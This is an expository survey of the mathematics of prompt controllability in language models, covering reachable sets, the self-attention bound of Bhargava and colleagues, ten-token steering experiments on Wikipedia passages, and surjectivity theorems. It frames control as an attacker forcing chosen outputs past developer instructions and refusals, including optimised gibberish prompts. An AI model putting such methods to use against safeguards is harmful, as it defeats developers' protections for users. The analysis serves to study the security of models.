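# Formal models of how prompts control language models, with unrestricted and restricted inputs

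## Language models as random maps from prompts to text

A language model is a program that takes text, called the prompt, and continues it one small piece at a time. For most users, the prompt is the only way to steer the model. Developers also put their own instructions ahead of the user's words and train the model to refuse certain requests, and some users look for wordings that defeat these measures. How much a prompt can control the output therefore matters for security as well as everyday use. Since about 2023, a number of researchers have studied this question mathematically, describing the model as a map from prompts to outputs and asking which outputs prompts can produce.

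The answers depend heavily on definitions. Two theorems may both establish that a model is "controllable" but concern different attackers, outputs and standards of success. Most of the definitions rest on the same few notions, starting with how a model produces text.

### From next-token probabilities to whole outputs

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or short strings of bytes. All tokens come from a fixed finite list called the vocabulary, V. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in their tutorial on randomness in AI systems, *The Token Not Taken*, put its usual size at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. V* is the set of all finite token sequences. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies control theory, the engineering study of how input signals steer a system, to prompting.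 It represents a language model as a function that takes a sequence from V* and returns a probability for each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the function returns 50,000 probabilities that add up to one.

Longer outputs come from repetition. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the lengthened sequence, until it draws a special end token. Write x for the prompt and y = y1 y2 … yn for an output of n tokens. The probability that the program returns exactly y is then

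P(y | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × … × P(yn | x, y1 … yn−1) × P(end | x, y).

Without the last factor, the product gives the probability that the output begins with y. This is a weaker event than the output being exactly y, since an output that begins with "yes" may go on to contradict it.

Since every factor is at most one, long outputs have small probabilities even when each step is close to certain. Twenty factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.12. For the product of twenty factors to reach one half, their geometric mean must be about 0.966. The total probability is also shared among many possible outputs. Hydari and Iqbal count 50,000^20, or roughly 9.5 × 10^93, possible continuations of twenty tokens.

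In some models of this kind, the probabilities of all finite outputs add up to less than one. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) give a two-letter example in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*. After any run of a's, their model adds another a with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise switches to b, after which it produces b forever. The finite outputs have a total probability of 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or one third, and the other two thirds goes to outputs that never end. Du and colleagues also prove that this cannot happen in transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, so for transformers P(y | x) is a proper probability distribution over finite strings.

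A *random map* is a function that assigns each input a probability distribution over outputs. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) calls it a stochastic map, and *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) calls much the same object a Markov kernel. Such a map is like a table with a row for every prompt and a column for every output, where each row adds up to one. An ordinary function is the special case where each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Gastaldi and colleagues point out that although P(y | x) looks like a conditional probability, x is only an index. The definition does not assume that prompts follow a distribution, so an attacker can choose any prompt, however strange.

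Composing two random maps gives another random map. If f maps X to Y and g maps Y to Z, the probability of z given x is the sum, over all y, of g(z | y) × f(y | x). A chatbot that wraps the user's words in a template, runs the model and converts the tokens back into characters is therefore a single random map from what the user types to what the user reads.

When tokens are converted back into characters, different token sequences can produce the same text. For example, "the" may be a single token, or "th" followed by "e". *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) therefore defines the probability of a text as the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that decode to it. An attacker who wants the model to write certain words succeeds if it outputs any of these sequences. Someone who can only type characters is limited to input sequences that the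 tokenizer produces, which are a proper subset of V*.

Most of the remaining definitions fit on a toy model. It has three possible outputs, A, B and C, each a single token after which the model always stops. Four prompts are under consideration:

| Prompt | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Most likely output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A |
| a | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | B |
| b | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
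| ab | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 | C |

### Where the randomness enters

In theory, the neural network always computes the same next-token distribution for the same sequence. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025), a paper on protecting private data in prompts, defines a language model as a deterministic algorithm that outputs a distribution. Only the response is random, because a separate procedure, the decoder, draws tokens from that distribution.

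Several decoders are in common use. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token. Plain sampling draws each token with the probability the model assigns it. A high temperature setting flattens the distribution, while a temperature approaching zero concentrates it on the most likely token, with greedy decoding as the limit. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, also describe two ways of excluding unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens up to a given cumulative probability. Both set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescale those of the tokens they keep.

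These settings change the random map, and with it what an attacker can achieve. After "ab", the toy model gives C with probability 0.45. A temperature of 0.5 squares the three probabilities and rescales them, which raises C's to about 0.53. Top-k sampling with k = 2 drops B and gives C nearly the same probability. An attacker who needs C at least half the time therefore fails under plain sampling but succeeds under either of the other settings. The network and prompt are the same in all three cases, so a claim about control is incomplete unless it specifies the decoder.

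One can also make the map deterministic by treating the random draw as an input. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, treats the sampler as a function of the next-token distribution and a random number between 0 and 1. Hydari and Iqbal do the same for a whole response, which is a sample when the state of the random number generator is left open and a deterministic function when that state, the model's weights, the context, the decoder and the numerical environment are all fixed. Let F(x, r) be the output for prompt x and random seed r. Then P(y | x) is the share of seeds for which F(x, r) = y. For the toy model, one can divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the outputs in alphabetical order. After "ab", a seed below 0.40 gives A, a seed from 0.40 up to 0.55 gives B, and anything higher gives C.

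For any single prompt, the two descriptions are interchangeable. Across prompts, the seed view contains more information, since many different functions F produce the same random map. This matters when Chatzi and colleagues ask what a model would have written if an earlier token had been different but the randomness the same. The answer depends on the sampler as well as the probabilities. They choose a sampler that adds independent noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing. It records the noise behind a text, changes the target score in the prompt and replays the same noise to get a version that differs in quality but otherwise stays close to the original.

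The distinction would matter to an attacker who could see the seed before writing the prompt. With the alphabetical layout, this attacker can get C only if the seed is 0.55 or higher, which happens 45% of the time. Changing the order of the intervals after "ab" to C, A, B, with the other prompts left alone, keeps every probability in the table the same. But C now comes out after "ab" for seeds below 0.45 and after "b" for seeds of 0.80 or more, so the attacker can get it 65% of the time. The definitions of control below assume that the attacker chooses the prompt before the seed is drawn.

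Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so in principle the output is a fixed function of the prompt. On real servers, however, the output can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can alter the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. The sums then differ slightly, which can be enough to reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. In an experiment from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B was given one fixed prompt in five batch settings. Four settings gave the same greedy output, while a batch of eight identical prompts gave one that first differed at token 58. Because the experiment used a single prompt, it shows that such differences can occur but not how often. Theorems about greedy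 decoding therefore describe an idealised computer, and they are least reliable for real servers when a target wins by a very small margin.

### What an attacker can reach

An attacker often writes only part of the prompt. The part the attacker cannot change is the *imposed text*, x0, such as the developer's instructions in a chatbot or the passage to be continued in a completion task. The attacker adds an input u to this text. Bhargava and colleagues put u before x0 and note that the reverse order is just as reasonable for other purposes. The *admissible inputs*, U, are all the sequences the attacker may submit. U can be all of V*, a subset limited by length, meaning or position, or only the sequences that pass a filter.

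The *target* is the output that the attacker wants, either one string or any string from some set. For a set, the relevant probability is the sum over its members. The *success threshold*, θ, is the probability with which the target must appear for the attempt to count as control. Together these fix the *reachable set*:

R(x0, U, θ) = all targets T such that P(T | x0, u) ≥ θ for at least one u in U.

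Bhargava and colleagues define reachability for greedy decoding, where every probability is 0 or 1 and θ drops out. They also require the model to generate the target, which excludes the trivial solution in which the attacker writes the desired output directly into the text. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) includes U explicitly in its definition of the reachable set, as above, but its targets are measurements, such as the length of a response or a score for how formal it sounds. Each value of the measurement corresponds to the set of all strings that share it.

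When the imposed text in the toy model is empty, greedy decoding can reach all three outputs: A from the empty prompt or "b", B from "a", and C from "ab". If prompts may have at most one token, "ab" is excluded and only A and B are reachable. Under plain sampling with a threshold of 0.5, none of the four prompts reaches C, since the highest probability any of them gives it is 0.45. Other prompts, such as "ba" or "aab", might give C a higher probability, but the table doesn't include them.

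So C is reachable by the greedy test but not by the threshold test, on the same four prompts. However, if plain sampling gives a string a probability above one half, greedy decoding must produce that string, because every factor in its product is then above one half and each token is the most likely one at its step. The converse is false, and greedy decoding can produce a long string that sampling almost never returns. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.3 at each of twenty steps, greedy decoding returns the resulting string every time, while sampling returns it about three or four times in a hundred billion.

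A set of outputs may be reachable even when none of its members is. At a threshold of 0.78, no prompt in the table reaches B or C individually, but "a" produces one or the other with probability 0.80. If A were a refusal and the attacker would accept any other output, "a" would be a successful attack.

### Arbitrary and restricted control

*Arbitrary control* means that every target is reachable when the attacker may submit any sequence in V*. *Restricted control* is what remains reachable when the attacker must choose from a smaller set of inputs. These are working definitions, since the literature doesn't use either term consistently. Bhargava and colleagues call a model output controllable if the reachable set equals V* for every imposed text, which amounts to arbitrary control under all imposed texts. Cheng and colleagues call a system controllable on a chosen set of values if inputs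 from U can reach each of those values from every initial text. Because U may be small and the values few, a system that meets this definition may be far from meeting Bhargava and colleagues' definition. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, repeats Bhargava and colleagues' definition and their more practical variant, which caps prompt length.

The limits on inputs and the limits on targets are separate choices. A study may allow any prompt but consider only the next word, or allow only short prompts but use whole sentences as targets. In the toy model with greedy decoding, the empty prompt and "a" are enough for complete control over the targets A and B, but they give no control over C. Calling this "partial control" would be misleading without saying whether the inputs or the targets are restricted.

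Adding prompts to U never shrinks the reachable set, because any prompt that achieved a target is still available and still achieves it. The reachable set may not grow, however. If the attacker has the empty prompt and "a", adding "b" produces no new greedy output, whereas adding "ab" produces C.

If the model, the imposed text, the decoder and the threshold stay the same, success under a tight restriction therefore carries over to every looser one, and impossibility under a loose restriction carries over to every tighter one. The reverse inferences do not hold. A proof that some prompt in V* yields a target does not show that any readable prompt does, and even if a filter removes every known attack, what the remaining prompts can do is still unknown.

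The rule concerns the range of prompts an attacker can choose from, and doesn't imply that longer prompts are stronger. For example, adding b to "a" cuts the probability of B from 0.75 to 0.15. An attacker allowed longer prompts benefits because they can still use the shorter one.

### Why a positive probability is too weak

Gastaldi and colleagues call a stochastic map surjective if, for every output, some input gives that output a nonzero probability. This definition is sensible for analyzing tokenizers, which is their purpose, but counting an output as reachable whenever the model can produce it at all is almost useless as a test of control. The last step of the network, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities that are all greater than zero, so under plain sampling every finite string has a positive probability after every prompt. By this standard, an attacker has arbitrary control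 over every such model even without submitting anything. In the toy model, for example, C already counts as reachable from the empty prompt, which produces it with a probability of 0.10.

Top-k and top-p sampling remove some tokens completely, so the test is no longer trivial with those decoders. But it still does not distinguish a remaining token with a probability of one in ten thousand from one that is nearly certain.

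The right threshold depends largely on how many times the attacker can try. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Two attempts with "ab" produce C at least once about 70% of the time. With "a", where C has a probability of only 0.05, it takes fourteen attempts to get past one half. If a single harmful output is enough to do damage and the attacker can easily make many attempts, a per-attempt threshold of 0.5 is far too high. But no realistic number of attempts is likely to produce a string with a probability of 10^−30. The threshold should be low enough to include outputs an attacker could get through repeated attempts, but high enough that the choice of prompt affects which outputs meet it.

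Very low thresholds also allow one prompt to count as control over several incompatible outputs. At a threshold of 0.2, the prompt "b" reaches A, B and C, though the attacker who submits it cannot choose which one appears. This cannot happen at thresholds above one half, because two different strings cannot both have more than half of the probability.

Cheng and colleagues estimate reachable sets by drawing inputs at random and discarding values whose overall probability falls below a small cutoff p. This cutoff differs from a success threshold because it applies to the average over the sampled inputs, which can hide the effect of a rare but very effective prompt. In the toy model, drawing the four prompts equally often produces C with probability 0.20, although an attacker who knows which prompt to use gets it with probability 0.45.

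### The order of "for every" and "there exists"

Reachability means that a suitable prompt exists, and most theorems about control combine this claim with one about every target, every imposed text or both. The order of the two claims changes the meaning. "For every target there is a prompt that produces it" allows a different prompt for each target, and is true of the toy model under greedy decoding. "There is a prompt that produces every target" would require one prompt to have three different greedy outputs, which is impossible.

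Even if every string in V* has some prompt that yields it, no single limit on prompt length is enough for all of them under greedy decoding. There are only finitely many prompts within any limit, and each yields one output, while V* contains infinitely many strings.

For attackers, the order matters most with imposed texts. Suppose the table describes the toy model under one set of developer's instructions, and that under a second set the greedy output is C after "a" and A after the other three prompts. Then "ab" yields C under the first set and "a" yields C under the second, but no prompt yields C under both. An attacker who knows the instructions before writing can therefore get C in either case, while one who has to write a single text for many conversations, without knowing what else they contain, cannot get C in both.

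The definition of output controllability by Bhargava and colleagues uses the weaker order of quantifiers. For every imposed text and every target, some input produces the target, and that input may depend on both. Their practical variant, k-ε controllability, keeps this order but only requires an input of at most k tokens to exist for all but a fraction ε of the pairs of imposed text and target in a dataset. A model can meet this standard with ε close to zero even if no single input works for more than a few of the pairs.

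## Steering the next word with at most ten added tokens

A few extra tokens can change which word a language model writes next. Bhargava and colleagues tested how often this works by putting up to ten chosen tokens in front of short Wikipedia passages and trying to make three models continue with particular words. They also proved a limit on what a given number of added tokens can do to a single layer of a transformer. For both results, they described the language model as a control system.

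### State, input, transition and readout

A control system has a state, an input that someone can choose, a transition rule that gives the next state, and a readout, which is the part of the state that counts as output. For a heated room, the state is the temperature and the input is the heater setting. Bhargava and colleagues take the state of a language model to be the whole token sequence so far, so the set of possible states is V*. At each step, the input is either a token from V, which the transition rule appends to the sequence, or nothing, in which case the rule appends a token that the model draws from its next-token distribution. The readout returns the last r tokens of the sequence.

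This system differs from the heated room in two ways. Its state grows by one token at every step, whereas the room's temperature remains a single number. The controller and the model also take turns adding tokens, while the heater and the cold air outside act on the room at the same time.

Bhargava and colleagues count a target as reached only if the model's output begins with it, so a model that first writes a sentence of explanation has not reached the target. They allow any input, including gibberish. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) had earlier proposed a control model that considers only meaningful sentences.

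Read literally, the transition rule adds the controller's tokens after the imposed text x0, but in the experiments they come before it. The order matters because models of this type process each token using only that token and earlier ones, so the controller's tokens can change how the model processes x0 only if they come first. Success with one order is therefore not evidence about the other.

Full output controllability is impossible to test directly because V* is infinite, so the experiments use k-ε controllability instead. On a dataset D of imposed texts x0 paired with targets y, a model meets this standard if

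P(y is not in R_k(x0)) ≤ ε for a pair (x0, y) drawn from D,

where R_k(x0) is the set of outputs reachable with at most k added tokens. If suitable prompts of up to ten tokens exist for 970 of 1,000 pairs, the model is k-ε controllable on that dataset with k = 10 and ε = 0.03.

A small ε is informative about control only when the dataset includes many targets that the model is unlikely to write without added tokens. If every target were the token the model would write anyway, ε would be zero with no added tokens.

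### What one attention layer cannot output

Bhargava and colleagues' theorem concerns *self-attention*, the main operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. At each position, self-attention takes into account a set of tokens, each of which has another vector called a value, and computes a weighted average of these values. A token's weight is e raised to a score for how well it matches the current position, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all the tokens in the set.

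Consider one position in the imposed text. Let g be the sum of the exponentials for the imposed tokens and h the sum for the control tokens, which are the ones the attacker adds. Let a be the vector that the layer outputs at this position when there are no control tokens, and let b be the weighted average of the control tokens' values. The output then splits into two parts:

output = g/(g + h) × a + h/(g + h) × b.

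The first part comes from the imposed text. Control tokens can shrink it by making h large, but they cannot change its direction, which is always that of a. Everything else has to come from the second part.

Suppose the target is a vector pointing east, and a points partly north. To hit the target exactly, the control tokens have to supply a southward component that cancels what remains of the northward one. In general, one splits a and b into a component along the target and a component orthogonal to it, that is, at right angles. The orthogonal components have to cancel. Both carry the same denominator, g + h, which drops out, leaving the condition

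g × (length of a's orthogonal part) = h × (length of b's orthogonal part).

The right-hand side cannot be arbitrarily large. Let M_u be the greatest length allowed for a control token's vector, and σ_v the largest factor by which the layer's value matrix can stretch a vector. Then b is no longer than σ_v M_u. Each control token contributes at most e^α to h, where α is an upper limit on the matching score. Bhargava and colleagues compute it from the corresponding stretching factors of the query and key matrices, which produce the scores, and from the maximum lengths of the control and imposed vectors:

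α = σ_q σ_key M_u M_x / √d_key.

Here M_x is the length of the longest imposed vector and d_key is the number of coordinates in a key vector. With k control tokens, h is at most k e^α. Dividing by g gives the theorem. The target is unreachable if, at any position in the imposed text,

length of a's orthogonal part > kγ, where γ = e^α σ_v M_u / g.

For example, let α = 1, σ_v M_u = 1 and g = 20, so γ = e/20 ≈ 0.136. Suppose the orthogonal part of a has length 1. With seven control tokens, kγ ≈ 0.95, which is less than 1, so no choice of seven tokens can produce the target. With eight, kγ ≈ 1.09, so the theorem no longer rules out the target.

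Seven control tokens have a combined weight of at most 7e, or about 19, while the imposed text has a weight of 20. At that maximum, about 0.51 of the unwanted component remains, and the control tokens can oppose it with at most 0.49. With eight control tokens at maximum weight, about 0.48 remains, and they can oppose it with up to 0.52.

Eight tokens may still be too few. Almost all of their influence must cancel the unwanted component, so if a has no component along the target, they can add at most about 0.20 in that direction. A target of length 1 would then be out of reach for any number of control tokens, because their values have length at most 1 and some of that is always needed for the cancellation. The inequality does not rule out such a target, because it compares only orthogonal parts. Bhargava and colleagues add a more general theorem that also covers length, but it amounts to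 saying that a vector with the wrong length or direction is not the target.

The threshold kγ rises in proportion to k, so the theorem rules out fewer targets as the control input gets longer. The 2026 survey *When control meets large language models* concludes from the rising threshold that longer control inputs extend the reach of self-attention. The theorem alone does not establish that, because a target it fails to rule out may still be unreachable.

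A larger g has the opposite effect on the threshold. If g were 40 in the worked case, γ would halve and the theorem would exclude fourteen control tokens instead of seven. In their appendix, Bhargava and colleagues suggest that a larger g may make targets easier to reach, which conflicts with their own inequality.

The result is also very sensitive to α, which appears in an exponent. With α = 5 and the other numbers unchanged, γ is about 7.4, and the theorem does not exclude even a single control token. Since α is based on the strongest possible match between control and imposed tokens, it can be far above any score that occurs in practice. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose when the matrices stretch a few directions much more than the rest. In their experiments, they search for prompts to whole models and do not test how many targets the inequality would exclude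 in a trained layer.

Extending the theorem to a whole model is harder still. A transformer also adds each layer's input back to its output and applies nonlinear functions between attention layers, and the proof covers neither. From the second layer on, the vectors at the imposed positions contain information from the control tokens, so the attacker can influence a vector that the theorem treats as fixed. The theorem also excludes only one exact vector, while a whole region of final vectors makes the same token most likely. It therefore does not prove that any word is unreachable for a language model.

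Although the theorem covers only one layer, its proof allows any control vectors up to the maximum length, whether or not they belong to real tokens. The theorem therefore applies to *soft prompts*, which are sequences of freely chosen vectors fed to the model in place of the vectors of real tokens. A real prompt within the length limit cannot do anything that is impossible for every soft prompt within that limit.

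### Ten tokens before a Wikipedia passage

Bhargava and colleagues tested three open models from 2023: Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, whose numbers give their approximate size in billions of parameters. The imposed texts came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and were 8 to 32 tokens long in the main test. Every target was a single token, and an attempt succeeded if greedy decoding produced that token immediately after the imposed text. The search started with one added token and tried longer prompts, up to ten tokens, until one succeeded. It used greedy back-generation for prompts of up to three tokens and greedy coordinate gradient for longer ones.

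They used three kinds of target: the token that actually comes next in the article, the 75 tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability, and tokens drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary.

| Targets | Model | Pairs | Reached with at most ten added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | Falcon-7b | 5,000 | 97.16% |
| True next token | Llama-7b | 5,000 | 98.64% |
| True next token | Falcon-40b | 500 | 97.00% |
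| Top 75 tokens | Falcon-7b | 1,875 | 89.39% |
| Top 75 tokens | Llama-7b | 1,875 | 85.49% |
| Top 75 tokens | Falcon-40b | 750 | 85.71% |
| Uniformly drawn tokens | Falcon-7b | 616 | 46.43% |

The results for true next tokens are the least surprising. The models learned to predict this kind of continuation, and the percentages include any passages where the model would have written the right token without added tokens. The top-75 test is harder, because at most one of the 75 targets for each passage can be the model's own first choice. But it used only 25 passages for each of the smaller models and ten for Falcon-40b, so the 1,875 pairs are much less informative than 1,875 separate passages would be.

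Uniformly drawn targets come closest to testing control over the whole vocabulary. Bhargava and colleagues put Falcon's vocabulary at 65,536 tokens, of which the top 75 are only about 0.1%, so the model assigns very low probability to most uniformly drawn tokens after the passage. The search reached the target in 286 of the 616 pairs. If these pairs are representative, an average of at least roughly 30,000 different tokens can follow a given passage when the attacker may add up to ten tokens, compared with only one under greedy decoding without added tokens. The sampling error in the underlying share is about four percentage points.

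Among the uniformly drawn targets that the search reached, the number of added tokens needed was almost unrelated to the target's original likelihood rank. Four or fewer were sometimes enough to turn one of the least likely tokens into the most likely. However, targets that were already very likely never needed the longest prompts. A word's low probability in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that an attacker cannot make the model produce it.

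For the true next tokens and the top 75, the logarithm of the share of targets not reached fell roughly linearly as the permitted length increased, so each additional token removed about the same fraction of the remaining failures. Bhargava and colleagues ask whether this holds beyond the range they studied. There is little reason to assume it does, because the line would have to flatten out if any targets were truly unreachable.

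These percentages measure success under greedy decoding. Under plain sampling, a target that ranks first with a probability of only a few percent would rarely appear. The models are also old and small by current standards, and are base models, trained to continue text but not to refuse requests. So the results don't show how easily someone could get a forbidden answer from a current chatbot.

The added tokens need not make sense. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) compares prompts found by optimisation with natural-language ones and finds that most tokens in the optimised prompts are rarer in the training text than their natural counterparts. The most influential tokens are mainly nouns and punctuation marks. Classifiers trained to distinguish the two types of prompt from the models' internal activations also suggest that the models represent them differently. A figure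 like 97% could therefore fall considerably if a developer accepted only ordinary prose, because many of the prompts behind it might be excluded.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

A successful search produces a specific prompt, which anyone with the same model and decoder can test by running it once. If the model outputs the target, the target is reachable, regardless of how the researchers found the prompt.

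A failed search does not show that a target is unreachable. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are 65,536^10, or about 1.5 × 10^48, prompts of exactly ten tokens. At the settings Bhargava and colleagues used, one run of greedy coordinate gradient scores about 26,000 candidates, so a suitable prompt could easily be among those it never tried. The search reached 46.43% of the uniformly drawn targets, and the status of the other 53.57% is unknown. Bhargava and colleagues at one point describe more than half of these targets as unreachable, but they also state, correctly, that such experiments give only a lower bound on the reachable set.

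The definition of k-ε controllability sets an upper limit on the share of missed targets, so successful searches are enough to show that a model meets it. On its 5,000 pairs, Falcon-7b is k-ε controllable with k = 10 and ε = 0.0284, and a better search could only lower that ε. Showing that a model fails the standard would require proving that enough of the targets have no suitable prompt.

For one added token, such a proof is feasible, because 65,536 runs of the model cover every possibility for a given passage. Two tokens require about 4.3 billion runs. The search must also check whether each prompt makes the target the most likely next token. If it only looks for the prompt that gives the target the highest probability, it can miss one that works under greedy decoding. Suppose one prompt gives the target a probability of 0.40 and a rival 0.45, while another gives the target 0.30 and no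 other token more than 0.25. The search would choose the first prompt, but only the second succeeds.

Occasionally one can prove that a token is unreachable without searching through prompts. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) examine the last step of the network, which turns a final vector into a score for every token. Each token has a weight vector, and in the simplest case its score is the dot product of that weight vector and the final vector. If a token's weight vector is a weighted average of other tokens' weight vectors, its score is always the same weighted average of their scores. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so this token can never have the single highest score, whatever the prompt.

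In two dimensions, suppose three tokens have weight vectors (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a fourth has (0, 0). The fourth vector is half of the first plus a quarter of each of the other two. Its score is always zero, and for any final vector other than (0, 0), at least one other token has a positive score. Greedy decoding will therefore never choose the fourth token, except possibly in a tie. The risk of having such tokens is greatest when the vocabulary is large and the vectors have few coordinates. Grivas and colleagues tested models whose vectors had between 256 and 1,024 coordinates, and such models typically have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens.

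Grivas and colleagues first run a fast search for a final vector that gives the token the highest score. If the search runs out of steps without finding one, they use a slower but exact linear programme, which either finds such a vector or proves that none exists within the permitted range of coordinates. They tested 7 language models and 143 translation models, and found tokens with no such vector in 13 of the translation models and none of the language models. These tokens were mostly rare and noisy vocabulary entries.

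When the exact test finds an impossible token, the result is much stronger than a failed prompt search because it covers every prompt, of any length, whose final vector lies within that range. For the seven language models, every token has some final vector that would make it the most likely, but a sequence of real tokens may not exist that produces that vector.

### From one token to whole distributions

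Bhargava and colleagues listed control of a model's output distribution among their open problems. An attacker might want to make a token nearly certain rather than just the most likely, or to divide the probability between several tokens in a chosen way. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, tested this kind of control over the next token in GPT-2, Llama3.2-1B, Falcon-7B and Llama3-8B. They built target distributions, searched for prompts that brought the model's output close to them, and measured the remaining distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical.

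The difficulty of matching a target distribution depended on its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability across tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Soft prompts came closest to targets with very low or very high entropy and did worst in between. For Llama3.2-1B, the divergence from targets with very low entropy was close to zero. When a target gives one token a probability of 1, a divergence of 0.1 in natural units means the model gives that token a probability of about 0.90, which is much stronger control than making it the most likely token. Real tokens generally did worse than soft prompts, so the result does not apply to an attacker who can only type.

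The poor results at moderate entropy may mean that no prompt comes closer, or that the search failed to find one that does. A known limit of the output layer gives some support to the first explanation. The final vector has far fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has tokens, so the model cannot match most distributions over the vocabulary exactly. But this does not show how close a prompt could get. Models with random, untrained weights gave the same pattern, so training does not cause it.

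One of the tests separates the explanations better. Wang and colleagues also ran Llama3.2-1B on random token sequences and used the resulting distributions as targets. A prompt that exactly matches each of these targets must exist, so if the search may use prompts of the same length, any remaining distance comes from the search. These targets were easier to approximate than artificially constructed ones, which suggests that at least some of the difficulty lies in what the models can produce.

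Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that current models are rarely controllable even on simple tasks. Their result is compatible with the high percentages from 2023, because they drew inputs at random instead of optimising them, and their targets were measured properties of the output rather than single tokens. They also derived statistical guarantees for estimates of reachable and controllable sets, but these guarantees depend on how the inputs are sampled.

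The general theory has advanced more slowly. The survey restates the self-attention theorem of Bhargava and colleagues, and its open questions on prompting match the six they posed in 2023. These include how control works when a model writes out intermediate reasoning, how much computation control requires, and whether one model can learn to control another. The survey also lists weak control over outputs of several tokens as a limitation of prompting.

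To produce two chosen tokens, the same prompt has to make the first one most likely after the passage and the second one most likely after the passage and the first token. There may be a prompt that easily produces each token separately but no single prompt that produces both in order, so single-token results do not settle the case of longer outputs. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) report in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that the maximum length of a transformer's possible outputs grows linearly with the length of the prompt.

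## Whether every output has a prompt that produces it

Two recent theorems reach different but compatible conclusions about how much an input can achieve, because they concern different inputs and outputs. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) considers vectors of real numbers that pass through the network once, and proves that the blocks of most modern transformers can produce every output vector from some input vector. Meyer and colleagues studied text that a model writes one token at a time. They proved that a transformer with limited numerical precision can output only finitely many token sequences, which puts almost all of V* out of reach. For prompts made of actual tokens, much of the answer follows from counting alone.

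### Counting prompts and outputs

Each prompt has one greedy output, so the |V|^m prompts of exactly m tokens have at most |V|^m different outputs. Since there are |V|^n strings of n tokens, the share of them that these prompts can reach is at most

|V|^m / |V|^n = |V|^(m−n).

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten-token prompts can produce at most a fraction 50,000^−2, or 4 × 10^−10, of all twelve-token strings. Including shorter prompts increases the number of prompts by only about 0.002%.

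This limit holds for every model, regardless of its size or training. Imposed text doesn't change it, because the attacker still has the same number of inputs to choose from. The true share of outputs that prompts can produce may be much smaller, since many prompts can lead to the same output.

With sampling, one prompt can reach several outputs, each with probability at least the success threshold θ, but at most 1/θ of them, because their probabilities add up to at most one. Prompts of m tokens can therefore reach at most |V|^m/θ strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a threshold of 0.01, ten-token prompts can reach at most 4 × 10^−8 of all twelve-token strings. Each additional token in the target divides this limit by 50,000, and the attacker would have to accept a threshold 50,000 times lower to offset that.

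The counting argument shows that some strings are unreachable, but not which ones. A prompt of a few words can produce a long text the model has memorised, such as a well-known poem. Nearly all strings of twelve tokens are gibberish that no attacker wants, and the counting limit allows for the possibility that the roughly 10^47 prompts of ten tokens can produce all the sensible ones.

### Prompts long enough to contain the target

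Once the prompt is at least as long as the target, the count no longer rules out any target. If the prompt has room for the target and a short request to repeat it, and the model copies perfectly, every string is reachable. This is arbitrary control in the sense defined earlier, but the attacker gains little from it. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that an attacker must already know a text to make the model repeat it, so this kind of control cannot give the attacker new information. They add that knowing only the opening of an answer may be enough if a fixed opening makes a harmful continuation more likely.

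Real models also have a context window, a maximum number of tokens for the prompt and output together. A window of W tokens leaves room to copy targets of at most about W/2 tokens, so no real model can reach all of V* by copying. Whether a transformer with an unlimited window could do so is a harder, theoretical question.

### Every output vector has an input vector

A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. For random maps, Gastaldi and colleagues require only that some input produce each output with nonzero probability. Jiang and Haghtalab instead treat the network as an ordinary function from input vectors to output vectors, leaving out the decoder.

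Their main theorem concerns *pre-layer normalisation*, a standard arrangement in current transformers. Before each operation, the network rescales the vector x to a standard length. It applies the operation f to the rescaled vector, LN(x), and adds the result to the original:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

Because LN(x) has limited length and f is continuous, there is a number M such that f(LN(x)) is never longer than M, so g moves x by at most M, however far x is from the origin. A one-dimensional analogue is g(x) = x + 5 sin x. The sine term never shifts x by more than 5, so g(x) takes arbitrarily large negative and positive values and, since it is continuous, every value in between.

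In higher dimensions, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a ball into itself has a fixed point. For a target vector y, let F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). Every value of F lies within M of y, so F maps the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 around the origin into itself. F therefore has a fixed point x, where x = y − f(LN(x)), which rearranges to g(x) = y.

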